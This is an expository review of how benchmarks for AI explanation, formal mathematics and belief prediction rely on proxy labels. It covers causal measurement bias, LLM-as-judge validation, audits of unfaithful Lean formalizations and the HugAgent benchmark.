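Two newer benchmarks require the same kind of causal chain but score it differently. In *From Cause to Effect*, Ghermi, Kalogeiton and Laptev (2026) show a model a video and ask for the events between a beginning and an end, such as how a selfie leads to a hiking stick hitting a groundhog. They still measure the chain's similarity to a reference, but they also test its content by having a second language model read only the chain and answer multiple-choice questions about what happened. If the chain leaves out a crucial event, the second model should get the question about it wrong. They removed questions that the second model could answer without the chain, or from the beginning and end alone. Two people who had the reference chain answered 94.2% of a sample of the questions correctly.

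This catches a chain that resembles the reference but omits the crucial link. It is less useful for a chain that gives a different explanation, because the questions come from the reference. For example, a reader who had only the advert explanation could not answer a question about how long most songs are. This limitation matters less for video than for WikiWhy, because the film shows what happened and a model that reports other events is often wrong.

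Allein and Moens (2026), in *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, evaluate causal chains without a reference chain. They ask models for every plausible chain between two events in climate discussions, for example from climate change through altered rainfall patterns to drought. They then check individual links against a database of 1,560 cause-and-effect pairs they extracted by hand from United Nations reports. Any chain can receive credit if its links are in the database. But the reports may omit true links, and most subjects have no such database.

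### An explanation of the event, not of the answer

A WikiWhy reference gives a worker's view of why an event happened, not why a model gave its answer. The labels therefore cannot support Ho and colleagues' description of explanation as a task that produces explicit, interpretable "thought" processes. A model that had memorized the Wikipedia sentence about Felder could answer correctly, write the three reference sentences and get full marks for an explanation that was plausible but not faithful. In the explain-only task, the model receives the answer, so it has no decision of its own to explain.

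WikiWhy can still test understanding of the world, at least when people grade the explanations, since a model that can explain how coal power leads to lost working days has shown some understanding. But a poor explanation is weaker evidence that a model doesn't understand. When GPT-3 merely repeated that the cause led to the effect, Ho and colleagues suggested that it might have memorised the fact. Tan points out that people often predict well without being able to explain, as most drivers can predict what a car's ignition will do without knowing how it works. A model could likewise know that Felder would have worried less about a three-minute song and still be unable to explain why.

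The worker's explanation may also be a guess. In one of the WikiWhy paper's sample forms, the worker has to explain why the similarity of *The Fault in Our Stars* to Stephen Chbosky's earlier film *The Perks of Being a Wallflower* led him to turn down directing it. The sample response is that directing both might have hurt his chances of an Academy Award and made him look like a one-trick pony. Both motives are believable, but neither is in the passage, and other motives, such as boredom, are believable too. A reference explanation of a person's motives therefore records only what a stranger found likely, whereas a knowledgeable outsider can check an explanation of how coal smoke causes illness.

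### Recognising an explanation

A test can avoid comparing texts by giving the model an explanation and asking whether it works. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) contains 3,008 pairs of assertions and reasons from Indian school textbooks and exams. The model must say whether each reason explains its assertion. In one pair, the assertion is that the cerebellum controls coordination and posture, and the reason is that the medulla controls coughing, sneezing and vomiting. Both statements are true and about the brain, but the reason does not explain the assertion.

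The correct answer is "yes" for 1,177 pairs. It is "no" for another 718, in which both statements are true but the reason does not explain the assertion, and for the remaining 1,113, which contain a false statement. The pairs with two true statements better test whether a model can recognize an explanation, because it cannot reject them by spotting a factual error.

Liu and colleagues score models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for a model that does no better than chance. If TP and TN are the correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN the incorrect ones, then

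MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TP + FP)(TN + FN)]

Qwen3-14B, an open model, accepted 938 of 1,175 real explanations and rejected 546 of 715 non-explanations, for an accuracy of 79% and an MCC of 0.55. None of the 21 open models did better on these pairs, and GPT-5-mini also scored 0.55 on a smaller sample. Larger models mostly made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. The smallest Llama model accepted only 12% of real explanations, while the largest accepted 85% of them but also 36% of the false ones. All of these models are well behind the strongest current ones, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating 0.55 as a permanent limit.

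They conclude that models mistake similarity for explanation. Among the pairs Qwen3-14B should have rejected, those it accepted had an average similarity of 0.580, compared with 0.547 for those it rejected. The difference is real but small, less than half the usual spread between pairs. Similarity is also a legitimate clue, since real explanations in the dataset tend to resemble their assertions more closely. A stronger test would reword the pairs to change their similarity without changing whether the reason explains the assertion.

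The labels are fairly reliable. Two experienced teachers checked 300 questions and agreed with 96% of the original labels. It is less certain that the labels capture causal explanation. A quarter of the questions are about mathematics, and in one example the reason why an angle is 110° is that it and its 70° neighbour must add up to 180°. This is a good explanation, but models are prompted to judge whether the reason "causally explains" the assertion, and a rule of geometry does not cause anything. A model that interprets "causally" strictly could lose marks.

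### Models that favour steps near the conclusion

Another approach is to give models correct reasoning and have them identify what matters in it. *ProofTeller* (Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models 150 computer-generated proofs about cells, recipes and drones. The models had to pick up to three key steps in each proof, summarise it and write a short message for a particular reader, such as a drone pilot.

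In one proof, a detached propeller and an unbalanced drone lead to a damage warning, which leads to a general warning and then to "warning level 5". The human annotator picked steps about the damage and wrote that the propeller had detached and the drone was unbalanced. Several models instead picked the last steps, which show little more than that there is a level 5 warning because there is a warning.

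Jobanputra and colleagues measured this tendency by each step's depth, which is its distance from the conclusion divided by the greatest distance in the proof. The conclusion has a depth of 0 and the most remote starting fact a depth of 1. If the most remote fact is ten steps away, picking the steps at distances 1, 2 and 3 gives an average depth of 0.2. The human annotators averaged about 0.4 overall and at least 0.5 for drones, while most models picked steps much closer to the conclusion. SmolLM3-3B, the smallest model, came closest to the human average but sometimes picked the conclusion itself as a key step, so a model can apparently have a similar average depth without similar judgement.

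The human choices are proxy labels too. After a trial round with feedback from an expert, two students divided the remaining 120 proofs, so each of those labels is one student's opinion. The prompt asked models which steps "contribute the most in deriving the final conclusion", without mentioning the pilot. A step next to the conclusion is a defensible answer to that question, but a poor answer to the question of what a pilot needs to know. Tan warns that such small differences in the question annotators answer can produce different kinds of explanation.

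Some evidence suggests that the bias matters to readers. An expert rated messages for 20 drone proofs where a model had picked steps near the conclusion. On a five-point scale, Llama-3.3-70B's messages averaged 2.5 or 2.6, depending on the prompt, compared with 3.62 in the main study. But Mistral-3.2-24B's messages averaged at least 4.1, above their main-study average of 3.85, and the comparison mixes different raters and subjects.

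ProofTeller provides another case in which similarity to a reference is misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's summaries were among the best by automatic scores, but five human raters gave them 3.65 out of 5 for covering the key reasoning, the lowest score among the four models they rated. GPT-4.1-mini had lower automatic scores, but the raters gave it 4.60.

In a 2026 extension, Jobanputra and colleagues tested whether models explain better when they see the whole proof or only the starting facts it depends on. Seven experts compared the resulting messages. For drones, the full proof gave the better message in 82.5% of cases, because its intermediate steps turned coordinates and speeds into a risk of collision. For cells, the starting facts gave the better message in 45% of cases and the full proof in only 17.5%. In one case, the experts preferred the message based on the starting facts because it named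 glioblastoma, while the one based on the proof mentioned only "cancer models".

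## The objection from causal measurement in "Ground(less) Truth"

The faults in StrategyQA's and WikiWhy's labels were found one at a time, when a reviewer disputed an answer or a good explanation reasoned differently from its reference. Guerdan and colleagues give a general account of how labels go wrong, developed for software that supports human decisions. Researchers usually evaluate both the software and its users by comparing their judgements with labels in existing records. But a doctor is thinking about disease and a judge about future crime, while the records contain only test results and arrests. When the records don't match what the doctor or judge is assessing, whoever understands the case better can score worse.

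### The causal diagram

A causal diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows that show what influences what. This one has five main variables:

- X, the recorded information that the software uses, such as a patient's medical history.
- Z, context that the software lacks but a person may have, such as what a caller told a social worker on the phone.
- D, the decision, which can combine a person's judgement with the software's prediction.
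- Y*, the construct that the decision-maker cares about, such as medical need.
- Y, the proxy label in the data, such as the cost of care.

X influences both the person and the software, but Z influences only the person. The decision can influence both Y* and Y. For example, enrolling a patient in a treatment programme may improve their health but worsen the proxy by raising their medical costs. Some causal links can run in either direction. A patient's history can contribute to a disease, and an undiagnosed disease can shape that history.

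The American healthcare software that used cost as a proxy for need fits this diagram well. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues report in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Yet the software was good at predicting costs, the task its developers had set. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out that it did so equally well for both groups, so a test of its accuracy on cost would not have revealed the disparity.

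The case also shows that criticism of a proxy can lead to a better one. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias among more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure. The new target is still a proxy, because records list only diagnosed conditions and people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses.

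### Five sources of target variable bias

Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between the outcome of interest, Y*, and its proxy, Y. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but their data show only whether the defendant was arrested again. Some offenders are never caught. Arrest rates can also differ between groups, and Guerdan and colleagues cite work by Butcher and colleagues that found different rates for Black and white people in marijuana cases. Someone who lives where the police make more arrests will look more dangerous than someone who behaves the same way elsewhere.

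Intervention effects arise because past decisions changed the outcomes recorded in the data. The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in child welfare in Pennsylvania, wanted to estimate the risk to a child before the county steps in. Suppose 40 of 100 similar families would come to harm without help, and help halves the risk. If the county helped all 100, its records show 20 bad outcomes, and a model trained on them will rate the next such family's risk at 20%. The county might then decide that this family doesn't need help. Coston and colleagues, whom Guerdan and colleagues cite, showed that such models underestimate the risk for high-risk people who would benefit most from an intervention.

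Selective labels are outcomes that appear in the data only after certain decisions. A court can find out whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge grants bail, and a child-welfare agency may know whether a case led to foster care only if it investigated. A model's accuracy on released defendants therefore does not show how accurate it would be on those whom judges detained.

Selection bias makes those missing outcomes more damaging. It occurs when X or Z influenced past decisions, so that some groups appear too rarely or too often in the outcome data. If judges usually denied bail to young men from one district, the data will contain few of them, and those few will be the ones whom a judge thought unusually safe to release. Models that predict re-arrest do perform worse for groups that courts have historically denied bail.

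Confounding occurs when something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose doctors give a treatment to patients whose electrocardiograms look alarming, but the model's data leave out the electrocardiograms. The treated patients were sicker to begin with, so they will do worse than untreated patients with similar records, and the treatment will look harmful. Standard methods of causal inference can adjust for differences in X, but not fully for a cause that is missing from the data.

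Intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding all depend on the arrow from the decision to the outcome. Without that arrow, only outcome measurement error remains. The number of jelly beans in a jar, for example, does not depend on anyone's guess. Guerdan and colleagues also count labels assigned by human annotators as cases without the arrow, since a moderator's decision to delete a comment does not change how toxic the annotators found it. By that reasoning StrategyQA is another such case, because a model's answer about Aristotle does not change the recorded answer. But the boundary is less sharp than the diagram suggests, because selection bias can cause problems wherever people collect data non-randomly, as Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge.

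Narrowing the problem to one bias does not make it easy to solve. Causal inference can sometimes estimate what would have happened under a different decision, but it does not help when the label would record the wrong thing under any decision.

### Measuring and predicting are separate steps

Guerdan and colleagues divide the building of such software into two steps. In the first, developers choose a measurement model, a rule that turns the available data into a stand-in for the construct, written Ŷ*:

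Ŷ* = Fₘ[X, Zᵣ, D, Y]

Zᵣ is context that the developers have but the finished software will not, such as a patient's race where the law forbids its use. In the second step, they train a prediction model to estimate the stand-in from what the software will have in use:

Ŷ = Fₚ[X, D]

Often the software will not know the human decision either, and D drops out of the second formula.

Developers can check the prediction model on held-out data, meaning cases kept out of training, because each case has a value of Ŷ* to compare with the prediction. They cannot check the measurement model this way, because Y* is missing from every case. A high score on held-out data therefore shows that the software predicts the stand-in well, but not how close the stand-in is to the construct.

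Many developers never state their measurement model. If they train on the recorded label, they are assuming that Y* = Y. Guerdan and colleagues list five published methods of combining human and machine judgement that make this assumption. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead use the experts' decision as the label where experts consistently make the same decision, and the recorded outcome elsewhere. This can correct some bad records, but it assumes that experts who agree are right, so if the staff of a child-welfare office share a prejudice, the software will learn it.

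When Y* and Y differ, a benchmark can score a model that is less accurate about the construct above one that is more accurate. Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes/no questions and its labels differ from the construct on 15 of them. A model that is always right about the construct scores 85%, while a model that reproduces every label, including the annotators' errors, scores 100%.

Errors that the model does not share with the annotators do less harm. Let a be the share of questions on which a model is right about the construct, and e the share of labels that are wrong. If the model's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels, its expected score is

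a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

The second term on the left is needed because, with only two options, a wrong answer matches a wrong label. With e = 0.15, the left side equals 0.15 + 0.7a.

| Model | Right about the construct | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 100% | 85% |
| Makes unrelated errors | 90% | 78% |
| Makes unrelated errors | 80% | 71% |
| Copies the annotators' errors | 85% | 100% |

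Label errors unrelated to the models' answers bring the models' scores closer together without changing their order, but errors that a model has copied put a worse model on top. Held-out questions do not reveal the copying if the same annotators, or others with the same habits, labelled them too. StrategyQA uses separate writers for its test questions, which protects against one person's quirks but not against a mistake that most people make.

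The pattern of the errors matters as much as their number, and Guerdan and colleagues describe three patterns. Uniform error adds random noise to every case, but a model can still learn an unbiased estimate of the construct from such labels. Class-dependent error affects positive and negative cases at different rates, as when a hospital misses many real strokes but rarely records a false one. Feature-dependent error varies with the characteristics of the case, such as a defendant's neighbourhood. It causes all the problems that class-dependent error does, and researchers have linked it to racial and other disparities in medicine and criminal justice.

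### When better prediction makes things worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that a model can get better at predicting the proxy while getting worse at predicting the construct. In its example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because more police make each crime more likely to lead to an arrest. A model given the neighbourhood as an input will correctly raise its prediction of that person's future arrests, when a prediction of their future crime should go down.

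More generally, if an extra input is positively related to the proxy but negatively related to the true outcome when the model's other inputs are held fixed, or the reverse, leaving it out gives better predictions of the true outcome. This version of the result assumes that the prediction is linear in the extra input. Random, independent noise in the labels does not have this effect, and more information then generally helps.

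Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. They had data on re-arrest but had to simulate who reoffended, under a range of assumptions about neighbourhoods and crime. Developers in the situation their theorem describes can likewise compute how an input relates to the proxy, but they usually have to assume how it relates to the construct and cannot check that assumption.

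### Five checks on a proxy

If held-out data cannot test a measurement model, something else has to. Guerdan and colleagues recommend five kinds of evidence, to be used together.

Developers can start by checking reliability and validity in the usual sense. Ratings can change with who the annotators are, how much context they see and how the instructions are worded, and developers can detect this by repeating the ratings under different conditions. Agreement is only a partial check, since annotators who share a misconception will agree with each other. To establish validity, developers have to argue for what the label should be related to, and people can dispute that argument.

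Outcome cross-validation partly tests whether a proxy measures what it stands for. Developers train a model on one proxy and check whether it also predicts others. A child-welfare model trained to predict new referrals should also predict foster-care placements and hospital admissions to some extent, but not outcomes unrelated to maltreatment. However, proxies can share a bias. If some families attract more official attention than others, they may have more referrals and more placements at the same level of risk, so a model could pass this test by predicting official attention. Hospital admissions are a better test here because a different institution records them.

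Biostatisticians use a related technique, the Hui–Walter method, to estimate how often diagnostic tests err when no perfect test exists. Latent class analysis, from the social sciences, likewise combines several imperfect indicators of a hidden category. It assumes the indicators are independent of each other once the true category is known, and two annotators who trained together might easily violate that assumption.

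Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong the proxy would have to be before a conclusion fails. Two models might score 85 and 80 on 100 yes/no questions, for example. Correcting a wrong label on a question where only the leader was marked correct takes a point from the leader and gives one to its rival. Three such corrections would reverse the ranking, so label errors on 3% of the questions could be enough. The analysis doesn't show how many labels are actually wrong. Guerdan and colleagues add that the field needs methods that can handle several biases at once.

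In a synthetic evaluation, researchers generate data in which they know the construct, add errors to the labels and see whether their method recovers the truth. Only this one of the five checks compares a result directly with Y*. But the researchers must choose the pattern of errors themselves, and they often choose the one their method was built to handle. If real errors look different, the results will make the method seem better than it is.

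In a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, Chouldechova and colleagues imagine software that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what concerns remain. In the healthcare case, this software would predict each patient's future costs to the dollar and still pass over sick people who cannot get to a doctor. Green and Chen applied the test to courts, where a perfect forecast of reoffending would not settle how much weight a judge should give to the defendant's liberty. The test takes little effort and needs no data, but it finds only the problems that the people doing it think of, and it cannot measure how serious those problems are.

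### What earlier experiments left out

Guerdan and colleagues also reviewed experiments on how people make decisions with the help of predictive software. They started from a survey by Lai and colleagues of more than 100 studies published between 2018 and 2021, added newer work, and kept the 72 studies that fitted their framework. Of these, 66 (92%) assumed that the proxy was the same as the construct, that people and software had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes.

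Only six studies looked at anything else. Two gave people information about houses that was unavailable to the software, one dealt with measurement error in judgements of toxic comments, and one with selection bias in hiring. The last two examined goals that judges have besides predicting risk. None of the six manipulated intervention effects or studied several biases together.

The count shows neglect, but it doesn't show that the 66 studies reached wrong conclusions. One of them, by Park and colleagues, tested whether people count jelly beans more accurately when they have to wait for the software's estimate. Its proxy is as good as a proxy can be, because a jar contains a definite number of beans. The count also doesn't cover language-model benchmarks, because the review left out studies of language tasks.

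The neglect matters most for studies of whether people trust software too little. In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who predicted the success of business students lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who had made the same mistake, which the researchers called "algorithm aversion". They measured success by combining grades, classmates' respect and the prestige of the student's first employer, which is only one way to define it. In a child-welfare office, a worker who overrides the software may be irrational, or may have noticed that the software predicts the wrong thing. The worker looks mistaken either way when judged by the recorded labels. Guerdan and colleagues found no experiment that could separate justified from unjustified distrust.

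### Items with more than one reasonable rating

The 2023 diagram gives each case a single value of Y*. That makes sense when the question is whether a patient has a disease, but less so when an annotator must decide whether an explanation is "helpful". *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a 2024 workshop paper, gives two reasons an item may have no single correct response. It can be ambiguous, when the instruction gives too little context to show what the speaker meant, or vague, when it depends on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype".

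*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects language models that grade the output of other models. Developers usually test such a judge by comparing its ratings with people's. Most of these tests use forced choice, in which raters must pick one option even when they find two reasonable. If a person and a model both thought that "yes" and "no" were defensible, but one picked "yes" and the other "no", the test would record a disagreement even though their views were the same.

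The reverse can also happen, because forced choices hide information. Suppose raters must say whether each of 100 texts is fluent, and they answer "no" for 60 and "yes" for 40. If every "no" was firm, "yes" is a reasonable answer for 40 texts. If they would also have accepted "yes" for 30% of the texts they marked "no", it is reasonable for 58. The recorded ratings are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which case is true.

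In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the standard tests sometimes picked a judge that performed up to 31% worse than one picked by a method that allows for several reasonable ratings. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives an example from a dataset of news summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one common measure of agreement with people, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

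These figures depend on a simulation. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues did not know which other answers the human raters would have accepted. They tried a range of assumptions, based on how the models behaved when allowed to choose more than one option. The results show that the standard test can fail badly, but not how often this happens with real raters.

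A fairly simple remedy is for benchmark makers to add a clearly defined "maybe" option or let raters tick every answer they find reasonable. If they already have forced-choice ratings, they can collect both forced-choice and multiple-answer ratings for a small sample, and about 100 items worked almost as well as complete data. Ticking several options may take raters more effort, and the method does not cover scores on a continuous scale. A "maybe" label would suit the StrategyQA answers that experts could not settle.

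### An audit of formal mathematics

Formal mathematics benchmarks also rely on a proxy. Someone translates a theorem from ordinary language into Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, and a model then tries to prove the Lean version. The proof checker almost never accepts a bad proof, but it cannot check whether the Lean version means the same thing as the original theorem.

*Ground False*, a 2026 paper, reports an audit of 367 such translations in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. The audit found 204 of them (56%) unfaithful, meaning that the formal statement does not correctly express the original. Of these, 104 were also mathematically false.

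A correct statement can become false when translated into Lean. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. So (a − b) + b = a, which is ordinary algebra on paper, fails in Lean for the natural numbers a = 3 and b = 5, because the left side is 5. A translation can also be true but too weak. If the original theorem is that an equation has exactly one solution, and the Lean version is only that it has a solution, a model can get full credit without proving that the solution is unique.

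No model can prove a false statement, so if a benchmark gives credit only for proofs, the 104 false statements would limit a perfect prover to 263 out of 367, or 72%. A statement that is true but too weak can instead make a prover look better than it is. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) examines defects in several Lean benchmarks and confirms, using corrected problems, that these defects can raise or lower scores.

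Researchers also use ProofNet to test autoformalization, which means translating theorems into Lean automatically. Some metrics check whether a model's translation is equivalent to the stored one. If the stored version is wrong, a model can lose credit for a correct translation or gain credit for making the same mistake as the human translator. This is the same problem as in the example of the 15 bad labels, but in a real benchmark and with a much higher error rate. *Ground False* reports that such metrics make the differences between models look smaller than they are.

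The same auditing procedure found that the share of unfaithful translations in six other benchmarks ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%, and *Ground False* attributes the differences mainly to how carefully people had prepared each benchmark. On another benchmark, miniF2F, the best reported accuracy was 97% for translation and 69% for proof, according to *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025). If the two steps succeeded independently, a system that did both should solve about 67% of the problems, but the best one solved about 36%. Mismatches between the formal and informal statements, which affected more than half of the problems, caused a considerable part of the shortfall.

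Some of the auditors' own verdicts are more secure than others. A counterexample can prove a statement false, but whether a true statement captures the meaning of a textbook theorem is partly a matter of judgement, as *Ground False* acknowledges. Language models can help find errors. In tests for *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, two models found most of the known errors but also raised many false alarms, so people still had to review what they flagged. The models were better at spotting explicit discrepancies, such as a mismatched definition, than at judging whether the Lean version kept the mathematician's intended meaning.

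## HugAgent and people's own reports as the truth

For HugAgent, Li and colleagues asked people for their own reasons for views such as opposing surveillance cameras, because nobody can check a stranger's reasons the way a mathematician can check a Lean statement against the textbook theorem. They considered having annotators read each interview and label how the speaker's views would shift, but rejected this because it would be slow and error-prone, and because annotators would mix their own habits of thought with the speaker's.

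One participant, interviewed about housing, opposed equity and explained that it meant taking opportunities from some people to give them to others. Without that explanation, an annotator could only have guessed at the meaning and might have guessed wrong, since most readers would probably assume that someone who brings up equity in a discussion of housing is in favour of it.

Li and colleagues also object to benchmarks that have one right answer for everybody. Many tests of social reasoning do this, and others use short invented stories whose writer decides what the characters believe. Language models add to the problem because they learn from text written by whole populations and tend to reproduce an average opinion. HugAgent is meant to measure whether a model can move from that average to what one particular person thinks.

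*Position* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the wider argument that simulating society requires simulating thought. Its hypothetical example is a town hall on flood insurance where language-model agents stand in for rural residents, coastal residents, urban planners and low-income renters. The agents all back the same subsidy plan and speak of equity and resilience, but they don't mention displaced tenants or lost income from land. Each agent sounds reasonable, so a benchmark that scored only stances or fluency could rate them highly. A city that relied on the simulation would not learn who would object or why.

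The position paper therefore proposes testing how an agent reaches its view and whether it revises that view sensibly when circumstances change. Researchers would turn interviews into diagrams of each person's causal beliefs, then compare them with the model's diagrams. HugAgent, by many of the same people, scores two simpler things.

### Two tasks about one person

HugAgent covers universal healthcare, surveillance cameras, and zoning changes that would allow taller apartment buildings. In the first task, belief state inference, a model reads a person's background and part of an interview and must infer something the person already believes. In the surveillance example, the participant said that people will oppose a system they can't trust and want to feel secure, and that trust takes time to build. The model must decide whether this person thinks more accurate and reliable technology increases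 or decreases support for cameras.

"Positive" is the natural choice, although the participant was talking about what makes people in general support cameras, and might personally oppose them however reliable they are. A correct answer here shows that the model understood the participant's theory of public opinion, which may differ from the participant's own reasons.

In the second task, belief dynamics update, the model has to predict the ratings a participant gives when asked how a change would affect their opinion. The participant considers a policy under which the operators keep footage for only two days and check it only after a problem. They answered 8 when asked how this would affect their opinion on a scale from 1 to 10. They then rated how much each of several reasons mattered from 1 to 5, giving privacy a 4 and freedom and "policy persistence" a 1 each.

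Li and colleagues write a person's belief at time t as

bₜ = (sₜ, wₜ)

where sₜ is the stance, a whole number from 1 to 10, and wₜ is the list of weights the person gives to K reasons. When new evidence e arrives, an update operator U produces the next belief:

bₜ₊₁ = U(bₜ, e)

In the camera example, e is the two-day limit and bₜ₊₁ consists of the stance 8 and the weights 4, 1 and 1. U stands for whatever happens in the person's head between the old belief and the new one. HugAgent records only the inputs and outputs of U, so a model can predict every rating correctly through a very different process from the participant's.

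The actual questions are less precise than this notation. The formal definition of belief state inference is predicting sₜ and wₜ, but the scored questions only cover whether one factor has a positive or negative effect. In the update task, "how would this affect your opinion?" could refer to the new level of support or to the size of the effect. The scoring treats the 8 as a new level of support and compares it with the earlier stance. The shorter storage period is also hypothetical, so the label records how the participant expected to react.

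### The questionnaire and the interview

Participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies. They first filled in a questionnaire about their background, their stance on an issue, and how important they considered each reason on a fixed list. The list had 13 reasons for healthcare, 12 for surveillance and 10 for zoning. The zoning reasons included traffic, affordability and property values.

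Participants then responded to counterfactual scenarios. One healthcare scenario combined lower national costs with longer waits, another saved each household $3,000 a year, a third kept private insurance alongside the public system, and a fourth limited coverage to essential services. The surveillance scenarios covered a trade-off between less crime and more false arrests, a short storage period, and community control of the cameras. After each scenario, they rated their stance again, along with the few reasons most relevant to it.

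A shared list of reasons makes participants easy to compare, but it misses any reason that isn't listed. The interview is meant to collect those other reasons. A chatbot asks one guiding question, then bases its follow-ups on the participant's answers, collecting 8 to 20 question-and-answer pairs. Participants can type or speak, and they can revise their answers at the end.

During the conversation, a language model builds a causal belief network, a diagram of concepts joined by arrows that show what the participant thinks influences what. The network starts with only the participant's stance. If the participant mentions privacy, it becomes a candidate concept, and it becomes permanent if the participant returns to it or sounds confident about it. Until the network has three central concepts, the chatbot asks open questions such as "Tell me more about public safety." After that, it also looks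 for missing links, for instance by asking whether privacy protection affects support for cameras positively or negatively, and how strongly.

These questions could produce some of the beliefs they are supposed to uncover. A participant who has never connected privacy with their view of cameras may start to do so because the chatbot asked how strong the connection was. Li and colleagues recognise that interviews could become "over-guided narratives", and suggest simple probes such as asking what would change the person's mind.

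Li and colleagues kept 54 of more than 120 participants. They removed people who kept repeating themselves, mainly disputed the task, or gave answers that were too short, as well as anyone whose network had fewer than five concepts. This last rule makes the networks more useful, but it creates what Guerdan and colleagues call selection bias, because it excludes people who hold a view for one or two simple reasons, and such people may be common.

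The 54 participants provided 356 questions for belief state inference and 1,386 items for belief dynamics update. The inference questions come from 43 of the participants on healthcare, 47 on surveillance and 51 on zoning.

### Which labels are really self-reports

The update labels come straight from the questionnaire. If a participant moved a slider to 8, the label is 8, and nobody interpreted anything.

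The inference labels are less direct. The interview includes short questions that ask participants outright whether a factor has a positive or negative effect, and Li and colleagues call those answers the ground truth. However, the prompt they used to prepare the task tells a language model to find up to ten exchanges that reveal the person's causal beliefs, giving priority to exchanges that need context. The model then writes a question about each exchange and determines the person's belief from their answer.

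Where the participant said "negative", the model only had to copy the word. Other answers require more judgement. In one sample answer, a person says that cameras make them uneasy and that they don't trust how the footage is used. The model has to decide which factor this is about and whether its effect is positive or negative. Li and colleagues wanted to avoid third-party interpretation, but here the language model is the third party.

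About 80% of HugAgent's labels are entirely self-reports, and the other 20% are at least partly a model's interpretation of self-reports. This affects the scores because if the model that prepared the labels tends to read ambiguous remarks as positive, and a model under test has the same tendency, its mistakes will be marked correct.

### How well models predicted people

To get the human score, Li and colleagues contacted some participants again after 14 days. Eighteen completed the second round, and the researchers kept the 13 whose background answers were consistent. Those 13 matched their earlier beliefs on 84.84% of the inference questions and 85.66% of the update items. These figures are a ceiling on consistency, but people can be consistently wrong about their own reasons.

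An update prediction counts as correct if it is within two points on the ten-point scale or within one point on the five-point scale. This is generous, since a model that rates every reason 3 is marked wrong only when the participant chose 1 or 5. The table therefore also gives the average error, with all answers converted to a five-point scale.

| System | Inference accuracy | Update accuracy | Average update error |
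| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants, 14 days later | 84.84% | 85.66% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.04% | 68.61% | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.39% | 67.57% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 73.36% | 67.13% | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.43% | 64.88% | 1.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.45% | 64.87% | 1.27 |
| o3-mini | 75.12% | 64.54% | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o | 74.66% | 63.11% | 1.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.95% | 60.55% | 1.35 |
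| Qwen2.5-32B | 77.17% | 58.96% | 1.40 |
| Qwen-plus | 77.57% | 58.93% | 1.40 |
| Qwen-max | 77.40% | 58.86% | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.18% | 58.82% | 1.40 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.30% | 58.21% | 1.43 |
| Full interview plus retrieval | 77.56% | 59.97% | 1.39 |
| Generative Agents | 76.19% | 58.22% | 1.40 |
| Retrieval only | 75.46% | 51.90% | 1.57 |
| Most common answer | 65.77% | 58.18% | 2.54 |
| Random guessing | 51.89% | 43.12% | 1.88 |

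The two retrieval systems and Generative Agents all run on Qwen2.5-32B. One retrieval system gets only the five exchanges most relevant to the question, while the other also gets the full interview. Generative Agents writes three general reflections about the participant, then uses them as clues.

The models come fairly close to the human score on inference. Li and colleagues resampled the participants to estimate the uncertainty, and they do not claim a clear gap on this task because the models' ranges overlapped the human range. They do claim one on updates, where no model's range went above 72.7% and the human range started at 80.9%.

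Scores on updates also look much worse next to a baseline that always gives the most common answer. GPT-5-mini beat it by 0.03 percentage points, and six systems beat it by less than one point. Only six of the 15 systems had a 95% range entirely above the baseline.

The two figures reported for this baseline are inconsistent, though. If 58.18% of its answers are within the permitted margin, those are off by at most one point on a five-point scale, and the rest are off by at most four. Its average error can then be no more than 0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 4, or about 2.25, but the reported error is 2.54. One of the two figures must come from a different calculation, so the near-tie on updates is less certain than it looks.

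A better comparison would be to repeat the ratings the participant gave before the scenario, since the models are supposed to predict the new belief from the old one. Random guessing and choosing the most common answer don't show how well this would work.

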